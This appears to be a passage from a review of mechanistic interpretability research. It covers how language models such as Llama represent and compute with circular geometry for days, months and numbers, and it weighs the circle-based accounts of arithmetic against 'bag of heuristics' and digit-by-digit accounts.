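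*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) notes that researchers had expected Llama to add months, days and hours on their dedicated circles. Experiments ruled this out in layer 18 but found a different circular computation there. Goodfire's *neural geometry* (2026), a summary from the company where many of the researchers work, describes the result as a mechanism that "manipulates circular representations of numbers". Both descriptions are accurate. Someone who had seen only the circle of months would have correctly guessed that Llama computes with circles, but would have been wrong about which circles it uses.

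### Does anything lie between Monday and Tuesday?

Engels and colleagues tested whether the points between the days on the circle have a meaning by giving Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In layer 30, the early phrase lay slightly towards Sunday and the late phrase slightly towards Tuesday. They concluded that positions on the circle reflect a continuous notion of time. In this test, they did not check whether the model used the difference in position.

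In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?", averaged its activations for each answer and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They then intervened by replacing the model's activation with points along this curve. As they moved along it from Monday to Thursday, the model's answer changed smoothly to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When they followed a straight line between the same two points instead, the model's probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes much of it went to unrelated words.

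Distances along the curve also correlated more strongly with differences between the model's output probabilities (0.99) than straight-line distances did (0.89). In a reverse test, the researchers searched for activations that would make the output change in this smooth way. The resulting path followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did (R² = 0.77 vs. 0.42).

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (October 2026) reached a different conclusion about the same model in *Spokes, Not a Ring*. They steered around a similar curve, but at the day's own token in layer 2, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train". Equal steps no longer had equal effects, because the output hardly changed near each day's point on the curve and changed quickly between those points.

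Gupta and colleagues also measured how much a tiny change to the activation in layer 2 changes the activation in layer 28. Earlier work had found that models tend to respond less to small changes around activations that occur naturally. They found seven regions of low sensitivity, one at each day, which stretched inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes. For changes along the ring, Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive between the days as at them, and Mistral was 6.7 times as sensitive. For changes in all directions combined, the ratios were only 1.12 and 1.30, and GPT-2 XL had almost no such difference. This is the weaker part of their case because, as they acknowledge, low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign that an activation occurs naturally.

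They tested the effect of time of day more directly, by giving Llama sentences such as "It was 7 pm on Monday" with 22 different hours. The activation changed mostly along a direction nearly perpendicular to the plane of the days. They reproduced the small shifts around the ring that Engels and colleagues had seen, but these were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of a similar size.

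They then used prompts that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Steering the day up to halfway towards its neighbour changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours (72 seconds). An equally large change along the direction that separates early from late, with the part along the ring removed, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Llama therefore represents the time of day almost entirely off the ring.

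Gupta and colleagues tested whether the space between two days on the ring represents uncertainty about which day it is. They used sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became equally likely, the activation stayed close to one day's spoke and moved towards the centre of the ring, not into the gap between the days.

They also looked for activations between the days in ordinary writing, using 49,678 web page excerpts that each end in the name of a day. The points for each day were widely scattered. They then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, leaving seven clusters. The surrounding text had mostly shifted the points for all seven days together.

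This test could not detect a word such as "weekend", which Engels and colleagues found between Saturday and Sunday in Mistral. Such a word may occupy an eighth fixed position, or the gaps between days may hold more than Gupta and colleagues found. Days are also separate things, so the result may not extend to colours or other quantities that vary continuously.

Whether a model computes with the ring doesn't depend on whether the ring is continuous. The network that adds modulo 113 receives only 113 different numbers, and it still adds them by adding angles. A model could likewise rotate a circle of days with only seven separate positions. The gaps between the days therefore don't count against rotation in Llama, but the patching between months and plain sums does.

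### What the choice of layer changes

The smooth and the stepwise results come from different stages of the computation. Wurgaft and colleagues intervened in layer 28 of 32, at the position where the model gives its answer, because they wanted the model to have finished forming its concepts. Few layers remain after layer 28, so a change in the activation there affects the scores almost directly. A change in layer 2 goes through many more layers, which can shrink some differences and enlarge others. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment with Wurgaft and colleagues' prompts, steering was smooth at the answer position in layer 28 and stepwise at the day's token in layer 2.

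They also measured how often steering produced the intended answer at each layer. At the day's token, steering worked about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and never by layer 22. At the answer position, it did not work before layer 18 and reached 83% by layer 31. This agrees with Feucht and colleagues' account, in which the model combines the inputs in layer 18. The curve in layer 28 holds an answer the model has already calculated, so it can control the model's output even if the model did not use it to calculate that answer. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that all their experiments manipulate the output and not the intermediate variables.

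A general effect may also explain why late activations match the output so well. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in later layers the angles between activations come to reflect how similar the predicted next words are. If so, seven answers that form a ring in the output probabilities should also form one in the late activations, however the model computed them.

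A clear shape can appear even in layers where interventions have little effect. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) examined how models represent the boundaries between categories. Patching in layers 5 and 8 changed a model's confidence by up to 0.62, but patching in layers 16 to 27, where the geometry was clearest, changed it by at most 0.06. A researcher who picks the layer with the clearest plot may therefore pick one where the model has already finished the computation.

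### What researchers need to show

These experiments suggest a checklist for anyone who claims that a shape is part of a computation:

1. **Place and time.** The shape has to be present at the position and layer where the model carries out the step.
2. **Effect.** Moving the activation along the shape has to change the output as predicted, and an equally large move in an unrelated direction should not.
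3. **Rival methods.** The experiment has to distinguish the proposed computation from others that give the same final answer, usually by finding an intermediate value on which they differ.
4. **Simpler shapes.** A line or another simple description should not explain the intervention results equally well.
5. **Working parts.** Researchers should be able to identify the neurons or attention heads that read the shape and write the result, and disabling them should damage the task.
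6. **Natural strength.** The intervention should work at about the size the shape has in ordinary use, and on individual prompts as well as on average.
7. **Points in between.** If the claim is about a continuous curve, ordinary inputs should produce intermediate points, and those points should have intermediate effects.

The fourth requirement is easy to overlook when a curve fits well. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct computes which of two numbers is larger. The model's activations for numbers form a curve that researchers can describe precisely, but changing the activations along straight lines was enough to control the comparison. The paper limits this conclusion to ordered quantities that do not repeat in a cycle, so it does not apply directly to months.

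The circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 in Llama have strong support on the first, second, third and fifth of these standards, and weak support on the sixth. The circle of months meets the second standard when researchers intervene at the month's own token, so it is part of how Llama reads the question. It fails the first and third standards as an account of how Llama adds. The helix in GPT-J meets the fourth standard for addition, but not the third.

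## Where do these shapes come from?

Llama-3.1-8B represents the months on a circle but uses other circles to add them, so arithmetic probably didn't produce the first circle. It may instead reflect how often months appear together in ordinary text. January appears near February about as often as November appears near December, and more often than it appears near July. A model that learned only which words occur together might therefore place the months on a circle without doing any addition. But word co-occurrence can't explain the circles in a network that adds modulo 113, because that network isn't trained on text.

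### How word statistics produce a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived the circle of months mathematically for word embedding models. These simple models, such as word2vec and GloVe, give each word one fixed list of numbers and learn only from co-occurrence, meaning how often two words appear close together. For words i and j, the researchers compare the probability P_ij of finding them together with P_i·P_j, the probability if the words were unrelated:

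M_ij = (P_ij − P_i·P_j) ÷ ½(P_ij + P_i·P_j)

The value is positive for words that appear together more often than chance would predict. Training a word embedding model roughly amounts to finding embeddings whose inner products reproduce these values.

Suppose that for the four seasons, the value depends only on how many steps apart they are in the year:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
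| Spring | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Summer | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Winter | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. Mathematicians call this a circulant matrix. If we multiply it by a wave that repeats a whole number of times per cycle, the wave changes size but keeps its shape. For example, (1, 0, −1, 0) is the cosine of an angle that turns 90° per season. The first row gives 1.0 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.8, and the four rows together give (0.8, 0, −0.8, 0). The sine wave (0, 1, 0, −1) also shrinks to 0.8 of its size, and the alternating wave (1, −1, 1, −1) shrinks to 0.4.

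These waves become the coordinates of the embeddings, and the waves that the matrix shrinks least get the largest coordinates. After we subtract the average of the four seasons, the embeddings are:

- Spring: (0.63, 0, 0.32)
- Summer: (0, 0.63, −0.32)
- Autumn: (−0.63, 0, 0.32)
- Winter: (0, −0.63, −0.32)

The first two coordinates place the seasons on a circle. The third bends the circle up and down into a saddle shape, which researchers compare to a Pringle.

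The general result, in simplified form, covers n words at equal intervals around a cycle. If M depends only on the distance between two words, and the embeddings have enough dimensions, the word at position x has the coordinates

√(2λₖ/n) · cos(2πkx/n) and √(2λₖ/n) · sin(2πkx/n)

for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Here λₖ is the factor by which the matrix scales a wave that makes k turns per cycle. (A wave that alternates at every step has no separate sine, and its coordinate lacks the 2 under the root.) These coordinates are Fourier features.

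Karkada and colleagues checked the assumption on English Wikipedia and found that the association between two months fell roughly exponentially with the time between them, whichever months they were. This pattern makes the slowest waves the largest, so a plot of the two strongest directions shows a plain circle. The predicted shape matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of a language model, Gemma 2 2B. The theory correctly predicted the periods and relative sizes of the waves, but usually not their overall scale.

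Calendar years don't repeat, so the theory predicts that they form an open curve with ripples. The Wikipedia embeddings formed this curve, with kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers unusually heavily.

The circle does not depend on texts that list the months. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months on a circle in the right order when all the month-to-month values were set to zero, as if the months were unrelated. Other words also carry information about the season. For example, "ski" appears near "December" more often than near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

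The theory does not cover how a language model uses context. The word embedding for "May" lies off the circle because "may" is also a verb. In Gemma, this distortion faded from layer to layer when the prompt made clear that the word was a month.

### Symmetries other than a cycle

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the result to other groups. Moving every month forward by one leaves the co-occurrence values unchanged, and such moves form a group. They proved that if the statistics of a family of words stay the same under any such group, the embeddings consist of entries from the matrices that represent the group. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks trained to combine permutations use the same kind of matrices, but those networks were trained on the group operation itself, whereas the symmetry in word embeddings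 comes from the data.

One test used the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Under the proposed symmetry, how often two chords occur together should stay the same when both move up or down by the same amount, or when an inversion exchanges major and minor. A co-occurrence table with this symmetry needs only 19 separate values instead of 300, yet it captured 82% of the variation in the real table. The predicted positions of the chords matched their embeddings with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. The strongest circle was the circle of fifths, which music theorists have long used to describe harmony.

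Other researchers had already found that language models place stars and constellations on a sphere. Storan and colleagues found further directions in five of the seven models that follow finer waves on the sphere, much as the saddle adds a faster wave to the circle of months. They also found a weaker version of the sphere in word statistics from four stargazing guides, where the cosine similarity with true positions was 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions. They had picked these four from 24 astronomy books because the guides' word statistics already correlated with positions in the sky, so the match is less impressive than the one for Bach.

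A shape that comes from text can reflect more than human convention. The circle of fifths came from Bach's habits as a composer, but the positions of the stars don't depend on human choices. The circle of months reflects both the human decision to divide the year into twelve and the natural cycle of the seasons.

The theory applies only to families of words with a symmetry, which many families lack. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) gives a similar account of concepts arranged in a tree.

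### Why numbers have periods of 2, 5 and 10

People use round numbers more often than their neighbours. In *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023) studied more than 1.7 million numbers in a collection of British speech and writing and found that roundness helps predict how often a number occurs. *Rounding and magnitude* reports that round numbers stand out more among large numbers than among small ones. Even simple counts of how often each number occurs therefore rise and fall in a pattern that follows the decimal system.

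Fu and colleagues found the spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in this raw count, without using a model. A spike means that a wave is much stronger than waves with similar periods. The same spikes appeared in the word embeddings GloVe and FastText, in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and in non-transformer models such as Mamba. The spikes alone are not evidence that a model does arithmetic, because they also appear in the raw count, which cannot do addition.

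To find out what the spikes do show, the researchers trained several networks on the same 10 billion tokens of web text and probed their embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, scaled so that guessing gets 0 and perfect accuracy gets 100.

| System | Odd or even | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet (a newer recurrent network) | 95 | 78 |
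| LSTM (an older recurrent network) | about 0 | about 0 |
| LSTM with residual connections | 85 | 39 |
| Raw frequencies | about 0 | about 0 |

A kappa of 85 for the last digit means the probe was right about 87% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The LSTM scored no better than chance, even though its wave at period 10 was stronger than the transformer's. Its spikes closely resembled those in the raw frequencies, which suggests it had learned little about numbers beyond how common they are. Word2vec also had clear spikes, but its kappa for the last digit was only 29.

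### A wave without a readable remainder

Fu and colleagues proved a theorem that explains how this can happen. Sort the numbers from 0 to N − 1 into T classes by their remainder after division by T, and average the embeddings in each class. For T = 10, one class is 3, 13, 23 and so on. The variance among the class averages equals

Φ_T / N

where Φ_T is the total strength of the waves with periods T, T/2, T/3 and so on, down to T/(T − 1).

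If Φ_T is zero, all the class averages coincide and no linear probe can separate the classes perfectly, so the wave is necessary for perfect separation. The theorem's claim that such a probe can't beat chance is slightly too strong. For example, if the even numbers lie at −1, −1 and 2 on a line and the odd numbers at 1, 1 and −2, both averages are zero, but a probe that labels negative positions even and positive positions odd is right for four of the six numbers.

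The wave is not sufficient, because the theorem says nothing about how widely the numbers in a class scatter around their average. To prove this, the researchers placed each number on a line at

e(n) = A × (remainder of n) + B × (number of complete Ts in n)

When T = 10, A = 1 and B = 0.001, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 lie at 7, 7.001 and 7.002, and each last digit has its own tight cluster. If B is 20 instead, they lie at 7, 27 and 47, and the last digits run from 0 to 9 repeatedly along the line. A linear probe can cut the line into at most ten pieces, so in this second case it can identify the last digit correctly for at most 10.9% of the numbers from 0 to 999. Φ₁₀ is the same in both cases because it depends only on A.

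Something similar happened in the LSTM, where the scatter within each class was much larger than the differences between the class averages. Residual connections, which transformers also have, reduced the problem.

Fu and colleagues criticize earlier studies, including Nanda and colleagues' and Zhou and colleagues', for inferring too much from spikes in plots of wave strength. The criticism is fair when the plots are the only evidence. But both of these studies also removed waves and measured the damage, and the theorem gives no reason to doubt those results.

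### What the text has to contain

The researchers then changed the training text, or how much of it the transformer could process at once, and retrained the transformer after each change. The spikes at 2, 5 and 10 appeared every time, but the probes did not always work.

| What the transformer learned from | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 85 |
| Sections with at most eight numbers | 77 |
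| Windows of 64 tokens | 72 |
| Sections with at most two numbers | 53 |
| Windows of eight tokens | 52 |
| Sections with only one number | 45 |
| Windows of two tokens | 41 |
| Text with runs of numbers from other documents | 29 |
| Text with random numbers in the usual proportions | about 0 |

The spikes appeared even with random numbers, which preserve how common each number is. To represent the last digit in a form a probe could read, the transformer also needed to see which words and which other numbers appear with each number. Sections with one number keep the surrounding words, and numbers taken from other documents still follow one another in a realistic order, but neither source of information alone was enough to match ordinary text.

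When the researchers trained two of these models further on six- and nine-digit sums, the model that had learned from ordinary text improved much faster than the one that had learned from random numbers. The two models could also differ in other ways, so this does not show that the readable remainders caused the faster improvement.

Scores for remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9 were near chance in the small transformers, which fits the view that the circles reflect decimal notation. But the larger DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, had a kappa of 84 for remainders after division by 7 and 92 for division by 9. A number's last digit is unrelated to its remainder after division by 7, so this model must have picked up regularities beyond round numbers and final digits.

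### When addition produces circles

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from random weights using only addition problems. How the tokenizer split the numbers affected whether these models developed readable remainders.

With three digits per token, 123,456 + 654,700 becomes two linked problems. The last tokens give 456 + 700 = 1,156, so the model has to write 156 and carry 1. The first tokens then give 123 + 654 + 1 = 778. Every output token is a sum modulo 1,000, as on a clock with 1,000 hours. Transformers trained on sums of up to nine digits developed clear spikes for 2, 5 and 10, and probes for these numbers were almost perfect. Both training methods the researchers tried produced these results.

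When every number and answer was a single token below 1,000, nothing wrapped around, the waves varied with the training method and the random starting weights, and the probes stayed near chance. In a direct comparison on six-digit sums, a tokenizer with three digits per token led to the usual circles, while one that made most six-digit numbers single tokens did not. This may explain why Zhou and colleagues saw no strong short waves in a GPT-2-XL trained only on sums, since all of its numbers were single tokens.

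The shapes also depend on the number base. When a model was trained on sums in base 15, probes could read remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. In base 16, the spikes fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes failed. Fu and colleagues point out that a remainder modulo 10 can be split into remainders modulo 2 and 5, and a remainder modulo 15 into remainders modulo 3 and 5, but a remainder modulo 16 cannot be split this way. The network could still have used circles in base 16. Networks that add modulo 113 also use circles at arbitrary frequencies, and a probe for simple remainders might miss them.

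Those networks receive numbers as arbitrary symbols, so the circles cannot come from the notation. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) traces them to the table of correct answers. Adding 3 modulo 113 moves every number three places around the cycle. The matrix for this move is circulant, like the table of seasons, and so is the matrix for adding any other number. All of these matrices therefore keep the shapes of the same waves. Wang and colleagues showed that when a network starts with small weights, the main part of each training update splits into separate updates for each frequency. An earlier explanation by He and colleagues of how the frequencies compete began by writing the weights as waves, whereas Wang and colleagues derived the waves from the training data.

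Their approach also predicts when circles should not appear. XOR compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ, so 5 XOR 3 (101 and 011) is 6 (110). The matrices for XOR keep the shapes of a different set of patterns, whose values are all +1 or −1. When the researchers trained a network on XOR for the numbers 0 to 63, its neurons developed these patterns.

The analysis holds only while the weights are small, and it leaves out smaller terms in the updates. In a test modulo 7, about half of the neurons settled on one main frequency, and the simplified equations predicted the right one for 93% of them.

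### Inherited shapes and learned procedures

These results support separate explanations for the circles' periods and their shape. In large language models, the periods mostly come from human practice. People write numbers in base 10, prefer round ones and divide the year into twelve months. If they had always counted in base 15, the strongest circles in language models would probably have periods of 3, 5 and 15. The circular shape follows from a symmetry rather than from human practice, and the same symmetry produces circles in a network trained only on a table of modular sums.

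Neither answer explains how a model learns to add. Word2vec has a circle of months but no layers that could compute with it. An experiment by Zhou and colleagues best separates the question of how a model learns to add from the question of where the shapes come from. They gave GPT-2-small pretrained number embeddings, and it learned to add perfectly. The embeddings had been learned from text, but the network still had to learn a procedure for adding from the sums. The embeddings contain more than circles, so the experiment does not prove that the circles alone were responsible for the result.

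Most language models learn their circles and the procedures that use them from the same text. That text contains many sums with their answers, and it contains trigonometry textbooks, but none of it trains a model step by step to add by rotating its activations. A model such as GPT-J had to learn some procedure that predicted the answers, and the circles it already had for numbers made certain procedures easier to learn. Feucht and colleagues showed, using the example of months in Llama, that a model does not have to use every circle it has. The modular addition networks started without any circles and developed them together with the procedure.

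The timing of these two steps is less clear in language models. When Fu and colleagues tracked a transformer as it trained on web text, the waves grew stronger and the probes became more accurate gradually and together, without the sudden jump seen in small networks that learn modular addition. They did not measure when the transformer began using the circles to add, so the procedure could have developed alongside the representation or only after it.

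## Can the same computations be described in words after all?

The circles that language models use for numbers mostly follow decimal notation, and everyday language already has words for much of it, such as "even" and "last digit". It is therefore unclear how much of these computations lacks a paraphrase.

### Variable, role and procedure

A paraphrase can name a variable, explain what it is for, or describe the whole procedure. The table shows an attempt at each for a language model and for the small network that adds modulo 113.

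| | Language model adding numbers below 100 | Small network adding modulo 113 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Odd or even", "last digit", "last two digits", "size" | None for a circle that turns once every 2.76 numbers |
| Role | The odd-even circle rules out the answers just above and below the right one | Each circle rules out a different set of wrong answers |
| Procedure | Turn several dials by the first number, then by the second, and find the number that fits every dial | The same |

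Nearly every variable in the language model has an ordinary name, and the short phrase "remainder after division by 5" describes the circle with period 5. These are human concepts, but their names don't describe how the numbers are arranged. For example, 9 is next to 0 on the circle with period 10, which the phrase "last digit" does not suggest.

The small network's circles are different. At frequency 41, one of the five it uses, the angle makes a full turn every 113/41, or about 2.76, numbers. We can still describe a number's position on this circle in a sentence: it is given by the remainder when 41 times the number is divided by 113. For 11 the product is 451, one short of 4 × 113, so numbers 11 apart almost coincide on the circle. The sentence is accurate, but it only restates the formula in words, and people have never needed a word for this quantity.

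The procedure is easier to put into words than the variables are. The wording about dials fits the Clock algorithm, and "find the point halfway between the two numbers and double its angle" fits the Pizza algorithm. Neither description is precise enough to replace part of the network, whereas Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 neurons with formulas. For GPT-J, a verbal description leaves out less of the known mathematics, because Kantamneni and Tegmark never isolated the step that combines the two helices, and no formula for it exists.

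### A bag of heuristics

A rival account describes arithmetic in language models almost entirely in words. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each make certain answers more likely, rather than following an algorithm or memorizing sums. The researchers say on their project page that their results make an additional algorithmic mechanism unlikely.

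The researchers studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J without further training. The prompts used all four basic operations on numbers from 0 to 300, such as "226 − 68 =", and the main analysis kept only those the model answered correctly. The researchers used activation patching to find which attention heads and MLPs mattered. In Llama3-8B, keeping those parts and holding everything else at its average preserved 96% of the correct answer's score on their scale. Six attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20. In the MLPs from layer 16 onwards, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

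The researchers then plotted how strongly each of these neurons responded to every pair of inputs. They recognized five kinds of rule:

- The number or result is in a certain range, such as 150 to 180.
- It leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 after division by 5.
- Its digits fit a pattern, such as 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place.
- The two inputs are equal.
- The result of a division is one of a few particular numbers.

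A program compared each neuron with each rule and found at least one match for 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation.

For 226 − 68, a neuron in layer 24 raises the scores of answers between 150 and 180. If another neuron raises the scores of answers ending in 8, both neurons raise 158, 168 and 178, and further rules have to separate those three. Each neuron changes the scores only slightly, and the correct answer, 158, scores highest because many neurons raise its score.

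To test the account, the researchers switched off all the neurons that matched one rule. Accuracy fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%, and it generally fell further on prompts that the rule covered than on others. For each prompt, they also switched off neurons whose rules applied to it, which impaired performance much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia, removing 25 applicable neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined, so they found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method.

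The labels also apply when the same problem is written in a different format. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. A core set of neurons was important in all three formats and consistently matched the same kinds of rule. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one corrected more than 97% of addition and subtraction errors.

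The rules are easy to put into words partly because Nikankin and colleagues looked for patterns people could recognize. They acknowledge this bias, and they found no clear pattern in the neurons that matched no rule.

### What a label leaves out of one neuron

Neuron 1463 in layer 17 of Llama3-8B has two labels: the first number leaves remainder 2 after division by 5, and so does the second. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe such a neuron with waves. They fitted the inputs of GPT-J's neurons with terms of the form

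c · cos(2π(a − d)/T)

where c is the amplitude, or strength, of the wave, T is its period, and d is its phase, the point at which it peaks. Suppose the Llama neuron responds to the first number a in this way, with a period of 5. The table shows its response for two possible phases, with an amplitude of 1.

| Remainder of a after division by 5 | Phase 2 | Phase 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | −0.99 |
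| 1 | 0.31 | −0.19 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.43 |

Both versions would get the label "remainder 2". To assign a label, the program lists the prompts that a rule covers and an equal number of prompts that activate the neuron most, then checks whether the two lists overlap by at least 60%. Here they would overlap completely for either phase.

The label therefore records the period and the phase to the nearest whole number. It does not record that the second version responds to remainder 3 almost as strongly as to remainder 2, while the first responds to remainder 3 less than a third as strongly as to remainder 2. It also omits amplitude, since the same prompts would top the list if the neuron's response were ten times as strong. The 60% threshold also makes the label less precise, because up to 40% of a neuron's strongest prompts may not fit the rule it is named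 after.

The strengths missing from the labels seem to matter for errors. Nikankin and colleagues expected the model to fail on prompts that too few rules covered, but the prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right. When they added up how much the neurons raised the correct answer's score, the total was slightly higher for the prompts it got right. That total depends on how strongly each neuron responds and how strongly it affects the answer, and the label includes neither.

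Labels lose the least information when the period is 2, because whole numbers then have only two positions on the circle, but they can still mislead. Feucht and colleagues call one of the two parity neurons in Llama-3.1-8B the "odd" neuron and the other the "even" neuron. The even neuron responds only when both inputs are even, although two odd numbers also have an even sum. Its activation is also always negative. The output weights of the two neurons point in almost the same direction, so the neurons push the answer in opposite ways only because of that minus sign.

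### Adding digit by digit

Another possible description in everyday words is that the model adds digit by digit, as people usually do when they add long numbers in columns. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) first looked at the mistakes Llama 3 8B makes in addition. When it added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit.

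They also gave the model pairs of numbers that differed in only one digit and asked which was larger. It was wrong 6% of the time when the units differed, 3% for the tens and 8% for the hundreds. If the model compared positions on a line, the pairs that differed in the hundreds should have been the easiest.

Levy and Geva then trained a separate circular probe for each digit on 1,800 numbers and tested the probes on 200 others. The probes read every digit correctly 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral 7B. Accuracy was much lower when the researchers wrote the numbers in other bases, and a single circular probe for the whole number was correct less than 1% of the time.

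They also moved one digit halfway around its circle, which should add 5 to it and turn 375 into 325. When they did this as Llama answered prompts such as "375 + 0 =", it gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of trials. In about half, it came close, for example with the changed digit off by one. The model therefore uses these circles, but it probably also has other information about the number.

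A model could produce this evidence without a separate code for each digit. On a smooth circle with period 100, the numbers 40 to 49 lie on one arc and 50 to 59 on the next. Dividing the circle into ten equal arcs gives the tens digit of every number, so a probe for that digit would succeed on the circle that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe. Half a turn would add 50 under either description. The two codes differ at the boundaries between tens. In a digit code, the tens circle would place 49 at the same point as 40, a tenth of a turn from 50. On the smooth circle, 49 is only a hundredth of a turn from 50.

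Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, tested whether models also calculate digit by digit. ("Modular" here means made of separate modules, not clock arithmetic.) They looked for MLP neurons whose activations distinguish sums within one column, such as 7 + 1 in the units, and then copied the activations of one column's neurons from one sum into another. For example, copying the units activations from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change the answer to 573.

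In Llama 3 8B, this produced exactly the intended change in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the larger Llama 3 70B, it worked in only 15% to 33.5%. When the probabilities shifted, it was mostly towards the intended answer and much less towards answers with other digits changed. But the groups of neurons were very large. In Llama 3 8B, on average 60% of each layer's MLP neurons belonged to at least one group, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

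Column addition also requires carrying, which rotation doesn't need because the angles of the two numbers add up to the angle of the sum. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, used a probe to read carries almost perfectly from Llama-3-8B-Instruct by layer 19, about where the sum also becomes readable. A carry is another variable with an ordinary name, but a probe cannot show that the model uses it.

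Baeumel and colleagues tested carrying by patching the activations of the units neurons from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, into 347 + 231 = 578. If those neurons also encoded the carry, the answer should become 582. In such tests, the probability of answers without the carry, like 572, rose much more than that of answers with it. They conclude that the model probably handles carries elsewhere.

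### Do the descriptions compete?

The two descriptions partly cover the same neurons. A neuron that responds to numbers with a certain remainder may be responding to the peak of a short wave, and a neuron that responds to numbers in a certain range may be responding to the peak of a long one. Baeumel and colleagues suggest something similar about digits. In a small sample, they found a neuron in the units group that responded to even results and one in the hundreds group that responded to results from 900 to 999.

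Llama's addition neurons are the clearest example of how both descriptions can apply. A simple rule can state which starting hours and steps one of these neurons responds to. But the neurons' outputs also combine to point roughly to the angle of the sum, which we would not expect from a list of separate rules. A bag of rules and a Clock algorithm are more alike than they sound, because the Clock also finds its answer by adding up evidence from approximate remainders. Anthropic's study of how a Claude model adds 36 and 59 likewise found one pathway for the rough size of the sum and another for its last digit.

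The studies also cover different stages of the computation and different addition problems. Feucht and colleagues analysed neurons in one layer, while Nikankin and colleagues covered the whole second half of the network, including the layers that turn a sum into an answer. GPT-J solved 80.5% of Kantamneni and Tegmark's problems but only 23% of those used by Nikankin and colleagues, which had numbers up to 300 and no instruction in the prompt.

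Nikankin and colleagues' rules include some based on remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13, for which the helix has no circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark also note that the neurons reported in Llama3-8B respond in ways they did not see in GPT-J. If these neurons are important, the rules describe something that the helix leaves out.

A model's errors are weak evidence for either account over the other. A helix with a weak long wave should give answers that are off by 10 or 100, but so should a digit code with one wrong digit. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained one probe to read the first digit that Gemma 2 2B was about to write and another to read the correct first digit. Comparing the two probes' outputs predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the model would be right. Circular probes read the digits about as well as more flexible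 probes, but a classifier with a separate direction for each digit did just as well, so this result does not show that the circle is the better description.

Numbers left out of the fitting are a better test of a formula, because it has to predict their exact positions. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a circle with period 100 to numbers that did not end in 3, the missing number 93 landed between 89 and 95, roughly where it should. A rule about results from 150 to 180 also covers untested sums, but it does not distinguish 151 from 179. The formula is also limited, because GPT-J's number code changes abruptly at 100.

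Researchers could test whether the model uses smooth circles or independent digits by sorting the results of the carrying experiment differently. After patching, the units circles should indicate a last digit of 2, while the longer circles should still indicate 578. A model using smooth circles would be more likely to answer 582 than 572, because 582 is nearer to 578, while one using independent digits would be more likely to answer 572. If the original answer had been 574, 572 would be the more likely answer in both cases. Researchers could therefore compare pairs in which the last digit changes by a lot with pairs in which it changes by a little. The published result combines 200 pairs. Such large groups of neurons may also carry some information about size.

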